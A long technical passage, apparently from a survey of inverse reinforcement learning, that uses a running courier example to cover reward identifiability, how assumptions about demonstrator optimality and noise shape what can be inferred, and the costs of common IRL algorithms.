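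Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two agents who share a reward and a known β but differ in their discount factors or their transition probabilities. The formula for R applies to each of them, with its own value function. Setting the two expressions equal gets rid of the unknown reward:

(1/β) log [π(a | s) / π̃(a | s)] = γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) Ṽ(s′) − V(s) + Ṽ(s)

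The symbols with a tilde belong to the second agent. These are linear equations, one for each state and action, in two unknowns for each state. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments "value-distinguishing" if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′) for all s and a

holds only when w or w̃ is constant. In other words, apart from adding a constant, no change to the reward is invisible in both environments. When the condition holds, either no reward fits both agents or the reward is unique up to a constant.

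The courier's environment fails this test, which is why the observer had to know that the walk has zero reward. If the walk has an unknown reward w, the two records give βy = 5 and β(x − w) = 5.5. A third discount factor would not help, because the courier leaves the depot at once and never returns that day, so adding the same amount to both of her options there would not change her behaviour.

With 20 states and five actions, there are 100 equations and only 40 unknowns, so often no reward will fit a demonstrator who breaks the assumptions. The observer can then tell that an assumption is wrong. For example, the courier's two records imply that at a discount factor of 0.7 she should take the near job 88.1 percent of the time. If she doesn't, the error could be in the noise model, the discount factors or the assumption that her rewards stayed the same.

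Cao and colleagues warn that the estimates are fragile when the environments differ only slightly. An error of 0.05 in the difference between the log-odds changes the estimate of βy by 0.125 when the discounts are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 5, as much as βy itself, when they are 0.9 and 0.89.

The observer also has to know the discount factors. Suppose the hurried courier's discount factor is 0.5 but the observer believes it is 0.7. The equations then give βx = βy = 10, as if she valued the two jobs equally. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes the same failure in a small test problem with two experts. For every pair of discount factors on a fine grid, exactly one reward, up to a constant, reproduced the experts' behaviour. About 40 percent of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks. With more experts, only the correct discount factors allowed any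 reward to fit.

### Deadlines and other environments

A time limit can serve the same purpose as a second discount factor. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies demonstrators who follow the maximum entropy model for a fixed number of steps in a deterministic environment. The reward function stays the same throughout, and there is no extra reward at the end. On the last step, the demonstrator's choices depend only on immediate rewards. On earlier steps, they also depend on the value of future rewards, so comparing these choices with those on the last step separates immediate reward from future value.

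Identifying the reward this way requires that the demonstrator can reach every state and is not forced to cycle through groups of states in a fixed order. Suppose she must alternate between indoor and outdoor states. Adding c to every indoor reward and subtracting c/γ from every outdoor one does not change her behaviour, because each bonus cancels the discounted penalty that follows it. Being able to stay put in her starting state is enough to avoid this problem. Cao and colleagues extend the result to environments with random transitions and to any known final reward.

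For two experts in different environments, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an easily checked condition for identifying the reward, and another under which the inferred reward leads to an optimal policy in a third environment. It also proves that identification fails when part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent's actions. For example, a courier may love sunshine, but this need not show in her choice of jobs if no job affects the weather.

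### Letting the observer choose the task

An observer who can design the tasks can infer a person's reward without seeing any mistakes. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a person whose own reward θ(s) stays the same across tasks, while each task adds a known reward. The person acts optimally for the sum of the two.

Their method uses an environment where each state offers two actions: stay forever, or move to a reference state with zero reward. The person stays if θ(s) plus the task reward is positive and leaves if it is negative. By adjusting the task reward before each demonstration, the observer can halve the range of possible values for θ(s) in all states at once. If the values lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations determine each to within 0.001. For the courier, this would mean raising a bonus on the far job until she switches.

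Because the size of the bonus is known, it also fixes the scale of the reward, assuming the courier values a unit of bonus exactly as the observer does. The method relies on perfect choices, so one mistake can send the search into the wrong half of the range, and the method has no step for going back.

Tasks set by someone else may never vary enough to reveal θ, so for this case Amin and colleagues count the learner's mistakes. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than a tolerance δ. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and bases its policy on the reward at the centre. Each correction cuts the ellipsoid through that centre. With d unknown reward values, the number of corrections is at most of order d² log(d/δ), however the tasks arrive. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than about d log(1/δ).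 A learner could therefore serve someone well without ever finding out what they value, provided that person keeps checking its work.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration from a noisy demonstrator. The environments come from a fixed list, such as a driving simulator with different road conditions. The learner first goes through the whole list in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

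The worst-case loss from using the learned reward, across all the listed environments, provably shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The length of the list affects only the first phase. An environment that isn't on the list may depend on some part of the reward that none of the listed ones reveals, and more demonstrations cannot remove the resulting error.

In tests on sets of 100 small mazes, a version without the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as 100 demonstrations spread evenly. The version with the first phase, which the proof requires, needed about 60 to do as well. The learner often chose mazes whose goals were walled off, where the simulated expert wandered at random. This showed that all the squares the expert could reach were worth the same.

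Another experiment by Villin and colleagues bears on the claim that rewards transfer better than policies. They gave several methods 100 demonstrations drawn from a varied set of ten environments, then measured each method's worst loss in 1,000 new ones. IRL restricted to a single training environment had a worst loss of 0.244, compared with 0.200 for behaviour cloning under the same restriction. Active learning without the first phase had a worst loss of 0.126. The advantage over behaviour cloning therefore came from seeing the expert in several environments.

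### Beliefs and the form of the noise

The calculations so far use the true transition probabilities, but people act on their beliefs. Suppose the courier thinks the far customer will be at home with probability q. The far job is then worth 0.9qy to her, and the two discount factors give βqy = 5. She may be certain of finding the customer and value the job at 5/β, or expect to find the customer half the time and value it at 10/β.

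Economists usually assume that beliefs are correct, which they call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and discuss what can replace it. If the reward is known, behaviour can reveal beliefs instead. In a 2025 study of professional tennis, Anderson and colleagues assumed the server's reward was 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances.

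Inferring beliefs and payoffs at once takes further assumptions. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of models of competing firms, covers several. An, Hu and Xiao (2021) identify beliefs in problems with a deadline by assuming that payoffs and transition probabilities do not change over time. Without a deadline, they also assume that beliefs about at least one part of the state are correct. The survey also reports evidence that Burger King held biased beliefs, and that assuming unbiased beliefs made the estimated effects of competition on payoffs much too small.

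Every identification result here also assumes that the demonstrator is optimal except for noise of a known form. Amin and colleagues allow no noise. Cao and colleagues require the maximum causal entropy model with a known β, as do Villin and colleagues in their main results. The economists' shocks must follow the Gumbel distribution and be independent from one day to the next. Rawat and Rust call these conditions restrictive and justify them largely by ease of computation.

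The form of the noise matters as much as its amount. A different courier might be distracted on 53.8 percent of days, when she chooses a job by tossing a coin, and take the better job on all other days. She too would take the near job 73.1 percent of the time, whether the far job was slightly worse or much worse, so we can infer only that x ≥ 0.9y from her choices.

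## The circular argument, premise by premise

As the distracted courier shows, an observer needs to know something about how well a demonstrator acts before inferring her preferences. Trying to learn this from the behaviour itself leads in a circle:

1. Behaviour constrains the reward only through an assumption about how well the demonstrator acts.
2. How well the demonstrator acts depends, by definition, on the reward.
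3. So behaviour alone can certify neither.

The argument has no single author. Its parts appear in papers and essays that are mostly about other topics, and some parts are stronger than others.

### How much one choice excludes

Suppose the observer knows only that the values of the near and far jobs, x and y, each lie between 0 and 1, and treats every pair as equally likely. The possible rewards then fill a square of area 1. An optimal courier who takes the near job must have x ≥ 0.9y, which excludes a triangle of area 0.45. If her choice might be costing her up to ε, the condition weakens to x ≥ 0.9y − ε, and the area of the triangle shrinks to

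(0.9 − ε)² / 1.8

| Largest loss the observer allows for (ε) | Share of possible rewards excluded |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0% |

The courier's largest possible loss is 0.9, when the near job is worth nothing and the far job is worth 1. An observer who allows for a loss that large learns nothing by watching her. If she reliably took the worse job, the same choice would rule out the other 55 percent of rewards.

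Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, find the same limit in a general MDP. Their example is a racing company that can watch test drivers and young talents as well as a professional, and that knows a bound on how far each falls short of the professional. With rewards between 0 and 1, no two policies can differ in return by more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the company's bound is that loose, it holds for any driver, so the company learns nothing from the weaker driver's laps that it couldn't learn from the professional's.

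The exact percentages depend on treating all rewards as equally likely, but the pattern is fairly encouraging for IRL. Watching a courier who may be losing up to 0.1 still rules out almost four-fifths as many rewards as watching a perfect one. The observer doesn't need a perfect courier, provided the bound on the loss is small compared with the rewards at stake.

A wrong assumption can do more damage than an imprecise one. In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans imagine Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and waits until the last day. Their program infers how much she values finishing the task, given that the work has a disutility of 1. A rational agent would do the task on the first day or never. After six days of waiting, a model that treats Alice as optimal apart from random noise therefore assigns a very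 high probability to her valuing completion at less than 1. When she does the task, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it started, because the model now attributes the whole sequence to noise.

Steinhardt and Evans also ran a model that allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to the immediate future. Given the same data, this model never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring about the task.

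### Mistakes depend on the reward

Suppose the near job is worth 10 to the courier. By taking it, she loses nothing if the far job is worth 11, but loses 8 if the far job is worth 20. Kim and colleagues make this dependence explicit by writing suboptimality as a function of a reward and an occupancy measure. Even an observer who knows the occupancy measure exactly still doesn't know the reward. Each candidate reward then has its own value of ε, and every such pair fits the record perfectly, so the observer can't use the record to favour the pairs where ε is zero.

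Behaviour can still refute some combinations of assumptions, as the courier's choices at a third discount factor might. Some actions also look like mistakes under almost any reward, but calling them mistakes still requires an assumption about the reward. A courier who spends a step walking round the block before taking the near job gets 0.9x instead of x, which is a loss for every positive x, provided she doesn't enjoy the walk.

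Predictive accuracy is a poor test of an inferred reward. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99 percent of the time. A model with the right goal could do worse if it contained small errors about how she pursues it.

*Data for IRL*, a research summary on learning human values, argues that an algorithm can't tell whether an action came from the reward or from irrational planning unless it has information about how irrational the person is. Its example is a risk-averse person who turns down a gamble with a higher expected value than the safe option. An algorithm that ignores risk aversion would conclude that the safe option had the higher expected value for her. Many economists would object that risk aversion is a preference, not a failure of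 planning. Her choices can't settle that disagreement, and formal impossibility results support the summary's argument.

### Where would IRL be useful?

The circularity also arises in practice. People want IRL for tasks whose reward functions are hard to write, but near-optimal demonstrators exist mainly for tasks that somebody has already mastered, where copying the demonstrator may be enough.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) see a need for other ways to communicate goals, because it isn't clear how to write a reward for scrambling an egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings. But they point out that neither IRL nor imitation applies directly when humans would struggle to demonstrate the behaviour, for instance because the robot has many joints and a very non-human body. People may still recognise good behaviour when they see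 it.

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) argue for copying the demonstrator's behaviour directly. They observe that researchers evaluate many IRL algorithms by the quality of the resulting actions, and ask why anyone should then spend computation on learning a reward. They also prove that learning a reward first can simply reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. Suppose an algorithm runs maximum causal entropy IRL over all possible rewards, with no penalty that favours some rewards over others, and then finds the best policy for the learned reward under the same entropy bonus. That policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also objects that IRL turns the relatively easy problem of imitation into repeatedly solving a hard reinforcement learning problem.

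IRL can still be useful, because a task can be easy to demonstrate but hard to specify. Abbeel and Ng write that they can drive competently but could not confidently state a reward function for driving well. They suggest that the true reward might be "personal happiness", which is hard to express as a function of the car's state. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, makes the same point by asking what people optimise when they ride a bicycle. Demonstrations of such tasks can also be easy to collect. Gleave and Toyer mention that car manufacturers can learn from the way their customers drive.

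Copying can fail even when the demonstrator is excellent. A small error by a cloned driving policy can put the car in a position that no demonstrator reached. The policy has no data there, so it makes larger errors, and these compound. Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with simple copying on a 128 × 128 grid. The copying policy repeated the expert's action wherever it had a record of one and moved at random elsewhere. It needed far more demonstrations than their algorithm to approach the expert's performance.

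Ho and Ermon say IRL has an advantage over cloning because it compares whole trajectories instead of single decisions. A method can compare trajectories without keeping the reward at the end, so this advantage only partly justifies inferring one. A better justification is that copying actions makes little sense when the machine has different hardware from the demonstrator. The uses of IRL that Parr lists include optimising the same reward on different hardware and understanding why people act as they do. For these uses the reward matters, and so does knowing how good the demonstrator was.

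### Matching a demonstrator without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm avoids the circularity by aiming only to do as well as the demonstrator. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the weights' absolute values add up to at most 1. For driving, the features might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something.

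The feature expectations of a policy, μ(π), are its average discounted totals of each feature:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ]

The return of the policy is then w · μ(π). If a learner finds a policy π whose feature expectations lie within a distance δ of the demonstrator's, the difference between their returns satisfies

|w · μ(π) − w · μ(π_D)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(π_D)‖ ≤ δ

This holds for every permitted w, including the true one, so the learner doesn't need to identify the true w. If the courier takes the near job on 73.1 percent of days, a machine that does the same will earn 0.731x + 0.242y on average, as she does, whatever x and y are.

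To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary one and looks for the weights under which the demonstrator beats it by the largest margin. It solves the forward problem for those weights and adds the solution to its collection. It then looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy in the collection, and continues until the largest possible margin is at most δ. This takes at most on the order of

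[k / ((1 − γ)² δ²)] × log [k / ((1 − γ) δ)]

rounds. At the end, the learner can choose one of the collected policies at random before each run, with probabilities that bring the average features as close as possible to the demonstrator's.

The guarantee holds with a finite number of demonstrations, but that number is large. With 15 features and a discount of 0.9, the formula requires about 19,000 trajectories to get within 1 of the demonstrator's return with 95 percent confidence, where the largest possible return is 10. The experiments needed far fewer. In a motorway simulator with 15 features, one author demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, and the algorithm reproduced the general character of every style.

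The algorithm gave collisions a weight of −0.077 when the driver tried to avoid them and 0.234 when he tried to hit as many cars as possible. In two other demonstrations, he hit cars equally often but for different reasons. In one, he drove beside the road and came back onto it to hit cars in the right lane, and collisions got a weight of 0.108. In the other, he stayed in the middle lane and ignored the traffic, and the weight was only 0.009. Abbeel and Ng's theory guarantees nothing about individual weights, but these fit what the driver was trying to do.

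The rest of a driver's behaviour can therefore help explain her collisions, at least if she drives as she intends to. A bad driver who kept swerving into the cars she meant to avoid could leave much the same record as someone trying to hit them. The algorithm would then find a positive weight for collisions, and the learned policy would crash about as often as she did. The performance guarantee would still hold, because it doesn't require the demonstrator to be near-optimal. Abbeel and Ng say that the expert tries to maximise the reward "without necessarily succeeding".

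So the guarantee avoids the circularity, but only by being weaker. If the demonstrator's suboptimality is ε, the learner's is at most ε + δ, whether or not anyone knows ε. This bound assumes that the reward depends only on the features. If the reward also depends on something they leave out, such as the passengers' comfort, the learner may fall further behind by an amount proportional to the size of the omission.

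### Going beyond the demonstrator

The circularity returns when a machine is meant to outperform the demonstrator. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, isolates the difficulty in what he calls the "easy goal inference problem". An observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find a reasonable approximation, in any form, to what the person wants. Christiano calls the problem easy because it assumes away limits on data and computation, but he still considers it wide open.

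Christiano starts from the usual standard in machine learning, that more accurate models are better. A perfectly accurate model of a person is enough to imitate that person, but it doesn't show how to do better. For that, a machine needs a model of the person's mistakes, to determine which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. He concludes that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair".

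Suppose the near job is worth 2 more to the courier than the far one on average, and she takes the far job on 26.9 percent of days. If those days are mistakes of the Boltzmann-rational kind, a machine that always takes the near job will do better than she does by 0.54 a day. If they instead reflect the unseen shocks in the economists' model, she makes no mistakes, and the same machine will do worse than she does by 0.63 a day. More data on her choices would not reveal whether the machine helps or harms her.

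Christiano notes that the error models in IRL tend to be very simple, such as random noise with a bias towards better actions. He doubts that a realistic model of human imperfections would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. That may be too pessimistic about particular, well-studied biases. For example, modelling hyperbolic discounting was enough to prevent the wrong conclusion about Alice, although Steinhardt and Evans designed that example and knew which bias to include. Christiano also raises a more basic worry, that cognitive science may show that the question of what a person really wants was not well defined.

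### Certifying competence from outside

Observers often have evidence of skill besides the behaviour itself. A chess player has a rating, a driver has passed an exam and has an accident record, and a surgeon has a record of patient outcomes. Chess's Elo system, which Christiano and colleagues use as an analogy for their own method, calculates ratings from game results. The difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the probability that one will beat the other. An observer can know that a grandmaster plays well without understanding why she moved her bishop.

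Parr describes a case with even more outside information, which he calls the "Olympic judges problem". An observer sees the total score for each skating performance and wants to know what the skaters are optimising. If the score is a weighted sum of features, ordinary linear regression can find the weights without assuming that anyone skates well. For the courier, accurate scores for one day with each job would reveal x and 0.9y, even if she had chosen the jobs by tossing a coin.

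This kind of evidence breaks the circle because it carries information about the reward from another source. Wins, crashes and judges' scores all measure part of what matters, and their value as certificates depends on how well they match the reward of interest. Suppose a certifier's measure differs from the true reward by at most η at each step. Any policy's return then differs by at most η/(1 − γ) between the two. A demonstrator whose suboptimality is ε by the certifier's measure has a true suboptimality of at most

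ε + 2η / (1 − γ)

At a discount of 0.9, a discrepancy η of 0.05 per step can add as much as 1. Somebody has to estimate η, and they can't do that from behaviour either. Still, an observer with rough knowledge of the reward can use it to bound the demonstrator's suboptimality, then use the bound and the behaviour to learn more about the reward. The bound doesn't have to be tight to be useful, since the courier's choice excludes 36 percent of rewards when the bound is 0.1.

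Many certificates show only that someone has met a minimum standard. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, by Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, draws on the theory that people often settle for acceptable behaviour instead of seeking the best. A novice playing a lunar landing game may be content to land without crashing, even if the descent is slow or jerky. An examiner who checks only for crashes would pass the novice, but an observer who took the pass as proof that the novice played near-optimally would conclude that the novice prefers jerky landings.

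Kim and colleagues' method requires a numerical bound on each demonstrator's suboptimality, which they acknowledge may not be available. They suggest tuning an unknown bound by starting with a mild value and gradually lowering it while monitoring validation performance and how badly the learned reward violates the constraints. This is sensible, but it still requires outside information, because the validation test needs some measure of good performance.

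Researchers can avoid this problem in simulations, where they choose the reward and can compute a near-optimal demonstrator for it, but it's less clear how well the results carry over to people. For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on synthetic and human demonstrations, using a family of imitation methods related to IRL. Their results suggest that synthetic demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones, and they warn that the very common practice of testing only on synthetic demonstrations may produce algorithms that perform poorly with human ones.

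### Narrow tasks and proof checkers

In a narrow task, it can be plausible that people act near-optimally, even without formal proof. People who drive the same route every day get plenty of practice and quick feedback, and they can easily see most of the consequences. Christiano accepts that simple error models can be approximately right in such domains and says this has been good enough so far. He expects the approach to work for driving between two points, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, where the consequences spread much further.

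A lack of near-optimal human demonstrators need not be a problem if there is another source of reward. In mathematics, AI has now solved famous problems that had defeated human experts for decades, so it would be a mistake to treat human proofs as near-optimal demonstrations. But a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, can supply the reward for a correct proof directly, which makes training a machine to find proofs a forward reinforcement learning problem. The checker can't determine which theorems are worth proving, so that part of the reward still depends on mathematicians' judgement.

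City planning has no equivalent of a proof checker. Its outcomes take decades to appear, and residents disagree about how to score them, so a planner's track record is much weaker evidence of skill than a chess rating. An observer could run an IRL algorithm on a century of planning decisions and get a reward function, but would first have to decide how good those decisions were.

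## Solving for an optimal policy inside the algorithm

Even if the observer settles how good the demonstrations are and accepts the maximum causal entropy model, most IRL algorithms need an optimal policy for a second reason. To check whether a candidate reward fits the recordings, they solve a forward problem to find how an agent with that reward would behave. Then they adjust the reward and solve the problem again.

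The definition of IRL doesn't require solving for an optimal policy. Ng and Russell's inequalities can test a candidate reward without solving for a new policy, but they need the demonstrator's complete policy. An observer with only recordings doesn't know what the demonstrator would do in states that weren't recorded, so most algorithms fill in the missing behavior with the policy that is optimal for the candidate reward.

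### The nested loop

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes most IRL algorithms as alternating between two coupled steps, one for the reward and one for the policy. For a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, the classic version is:

```
choose starting weights w
repeat
    π ← optimal policy for the reward with weights w    (inner loop)
    g ← demonstrator's average feature totals − those of π
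    w ← w + step size × g
until g is close to zero
```

If the demonstrator collects more of a feature than π does, the weight on that feature goes up. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) proves that g is the gradient of the log-likelihood of the demonstrations when β = 1. Each update therefore makes the recorded behaviour more probable if the step is small enough.

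Suppose the courier chooses the near job on 73.1 percent of days, β is 1, and the observer knows that the far job is worth 10, which makes the far route worth 9. The observer first guesses that the near job is also worth 9, so the model predicts an even split. The observed rate is 0.231 higher than the predicted rate, so a step size of 4 raises the guess to 9.92. The model now predicts 71.6 percent, the next guess is 9.98, and the guesses approach the correct value of 10.

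The courier's inner loop is a single formula because she makes one choice a day. In a larger MDP with known transitions, a computer can find the policy by applying the soft Bellman equation repeatedly to every state. Kang proves that each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so 66 sweeps are enough to cut the error to a thousandth when γ is 0.9, and 688 when it is 0.99. With 10,000 states and five actions, one sweep can require 500 million multiplications, and the outer loop repeats all the sweeps after every change to the reward. The number of states can also be much larger, since ten state variables with ten values each make ten billion states.

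A learner who doesn't know the transitions must find the policy by trial and error, which can take far longer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* proves that, in the worst case, the standard algorithms need on the order of |A|^T interactions with the environment to bring the learner's return within half the optimal return of the expert's, where |A| is the number of actions and T the number of steps. For example, a tree with five branches at each of 20 steps has about 95 trillion paths, and the reward could be at the end of just one. Few real tasks are this hard, but sparse rewards and long horizons are common.

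### Updating the reward and policy together

Finding the exact optimal policy for a reward that is about to change has little value. Zeng and colleagues replace the inner loop with one round of policy improvement. They then sample one trajectory from the demonstrator and one from the learner, and use the difference between them to update the reward.

The danger is that the policy falls so far behind the changing reward that the comparison with the demonstrator becomes misleading. Zeng and colleagues bound this lag. If e_k is the largest error in the learner's action values at round k, then

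e_k ≤ γ e_{k−1} + 2L × (size of the last change in the reward's parameters)

where L measures how strongly the optimal values depend on those parameters. If γ is 0.9 and the last term never exceeds 0.01, the error settles at no more than 0.1. Smaller reward updates let the policy keep up. With a step size proportional to 1/√K over K rounds, both the average lag of the policy and the average squared gradient shrink in proportion to 1/√K. Halving either one takes four times as many rounds, but each round is cheap.

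This guarantees convergence to a point where the gradient is zero. If the reward is linear in its features, such a point is the best fit overall. If the reward is a neural network, the algorithm may stop at a worse point.

In tests on simulated robots with a single recorded trajectory, the method scored 3,122 on a hopping task, against 3,593 for the demonstrator and 20 for behaviour cloning. Zeng and colleagues also learned a reward from a four-legged robot and used it to train a disabled version of the same robot, which scored 188, compared with 320 when trained on the true reward. IQ-Learn, which avoids the inner loop by learning action values and extracting a reward from them, scored −1. Its action values depend on how the original robot moves, so its reward was of little use for a different one.

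Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, remove policy optimisation altogether. For continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies, the maximum causal entropy model implies that

∇ₐ log π(a | s) = β ∇ₐ Q_soft(s, a)

The left-hand side is the direction in which a small change to the action makes it more typical of the demonstrator. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic actions, estimates this direction from the recordings. Chen and colleagues fit action values to that estimate, then subtract the discounted value of the next state to get a reward.

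The slopes leave one constant unknown in each state, the same freedom in V that the maximum causal entropy model always leaves. Two papers settle this by convention, as Ng and Russell did with their margin. Chen and colleagues choose the constants by keeping the implied rewards small and setting values to zero where the task ends. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) also selects one reward by least squares, and proves finite-sample guarantees for estimating it.

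On a simulated kitchen task, the loop-free method took 1.87 hours, compared with 3.33 for the next fastest method and 18.42 for the method of Zeng and colleagues. Over six tasks, its rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, compared with 0.69 for Zeng and colleagues' method. The loop-free method did worse with fewer demonstrations, because it learns values from the neighbourhood of recorded actions. Its derivation also requires a demonstrator who is optimal apart from the model's noise, because otherwise the equation linking her action probabilities to her values doesn't hold.

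### Starting from the demonstrator's states

Recordings can also make the search easier. In the tree with 95 trillion paths, a demonstrator who reaches the reward reveals the 20 choices that lead there. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* therefore starts the learner in states that the demonstrator visited.

One of its algorithms works backwards. It places the learner in states from the last step of the demonstrations and finds a policy for that step alone. It then moves back one step, tries random actions there, and follows the policy it has already learned to the end. Each step needs at most on the order of

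T³ |A|² / κ²

interactions, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, where κ is the permitted training error. With 20 steps, five actions and κ = 0.1, this comes to 400 million interactions for all the steps together, before the constants and the logarithm. That is still a lot, but it grows polynomially with the horizon instead of exponentially.

The drawback is that errors may compound. Suppose a policy has a probability κ of making an irrecoverable mistake at each step, and each later step would have earned 1. An early mistake forfeits almost all the reward, so the expected loss is roughly κT²/2. With κ = 0.001 and T = 100, that is about 5, whereas mistakes that each lost a single reward would add up to only 0.1. The backward algorithm can lose as much as κT², and behaviour cloning's worst-case loss grows at the same rate.

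The backward algorithm can still do better than cloning, because it plays out the consequences of each action. For example, suppose a grid has three rows, the demonstrator walks along the middle one, and only the top two give rewards. The learner's policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row, and its later policies go straight ahead. Cloning copies the demonstrator's first step, so a slip leaves the learner in the bottom row with no further rewards. The backward algorithm learns to move up first, so that a slip takes it only to the middle row, where it still collects rewards.

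A compromise is to start some practice runs from the demonstrator's states and the rest in the usual way. With 25 demonstrations per task, this learned faster in four of five simulated environments than the same method without such starts. In the mazes, where exploration is hardest, always starting from the demonstrator's states worked best. These methods need a simulator that can start in any chosen state, which a physical robot usually can't do.

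The method also needs a demonstrator who visits good states. If she never enters the corridor that leads to the largest reward, starting from states she visited won't help the learner find it. The guarantee still holds, since it only requires a policy nearly as good as hers. But because the search no longer has to find the optimal policy for each candidate reward, it is a weaker test of whether she was optimal. A reward that makes the unexplored corridor very valuable should count as a poor explanation of her behaviour, but a learner that never explores the corridor may not find the better policy that would show this.

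### Learners that cannot copy the demonstrator

These guarantees assume that the learner can carry out the demonstrator's policy, which a robot with different joints or poorer sensors may be unable to do. Jia and colleagues proved in 2024 that learning can be intractable in such cases, and Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues apply the result to IRL in *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*. For any C up to 2^T, where T is the number of steps, there are two-action problems in which the learner has C policies to choose from, none of them the demonstrator's, and needs on the order of C queries to find one within 1/4 of optimal. With 30 steps, C can exceed a billion.

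The queries may be to a simulator or to an expert who reports the exact value of any action. The result holds even if the learner knows the true reward, so ignorance of the reward is not what makes these problems hard. Nor is a shortage of demonstrations. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, give a method that needs few demonstrations when the transitions are known, but it has to compare every pair of policies. For a million policies, that is 500 billion comparisons. (In their title, "misspecification" means that the learner can't reproduce the demonstrator's policy, not that the behavioural model is wrong.)

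Efficient learning becomes possible under a condition called reward-agnostic policy completeness. Let A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) be the gain from taking action a once in state s instead of following the current policy. For a given current policy and reward, the shortfall is the average gain from the best possible actions at the demonstrator's states, minus the largest average gain that any of the learner's own policies can achieve there. The completeness error c is the largest shortfall over all the learner's current policies and all candidate rewards. It can be small even if the learner cannot copy the demonstrator, as long as the learner has other actions that are nearly as good.

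With unlimited demonstrations, the learner's shortfall is then at most

T c + T² κ + T √(log M / n)

for M candidate rewards and n rounds, where κ is again the error in solving for the policy. More rounds shrink the last term and more practice shrinks the second, but nothing the algorithm does can reduce c. If κ is no more than 1/T and c doesn't grow with T, the bound grows only linearly with the horizon, so errors don't compound. That is a weaker promise than it sounds. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can fall behind by more than T anyway, and the bound is informative only when c and Tκ add up to well under 1.

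A robot might be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but unable to reach that point, so practising the second half would be wasted effort. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add starting states from other recordings, such as those of a mediocre robot with the same body. These recordings help if they cover the states that the learner's own best policy would visit. Their quality matters less because they aren't used to infer the reward.

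### How much data the inverse problem needs

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, conclude that it is "not much harder" in a certain sense. Their aim is to recover every feasible reward, using recordings and no further access to the environment. To estimate the values these rewards imply to within κ, their algorithm needs on the order of

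T⁴ |S| C* log N / κ²

recorded runs, ignoring smaller terms. Ordinary reinforcement learning from recordings has a similar requirement without log N, which reflects the need to be accurate for all feasible rewards at once. Since log N is at most roughly the number of states, doubling the states doubles the data for the ordinary problem and can quadruple it for the inverse one.

The factor C* measures coverage by comparing how often the policy of interest visits each state-action pair with how often that pair appears in the recordings. It equals 1 when the recordings come from the demonstrator and the observer cares only about the demonstrator's behaviour. It is infinite if the policy of interest visits a pair that never appears in the recordings. The algorithm also lowers its reward estimates where data are scarce, so that a planner won't pursue rewards that are only estimation errors.

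The definition of a feasible reward assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, so the theorem gives the amount of data needed to infer rewards under that assumption. The algorithm would return a set of rewards just as efficiently if the demonstrator were incompetent.

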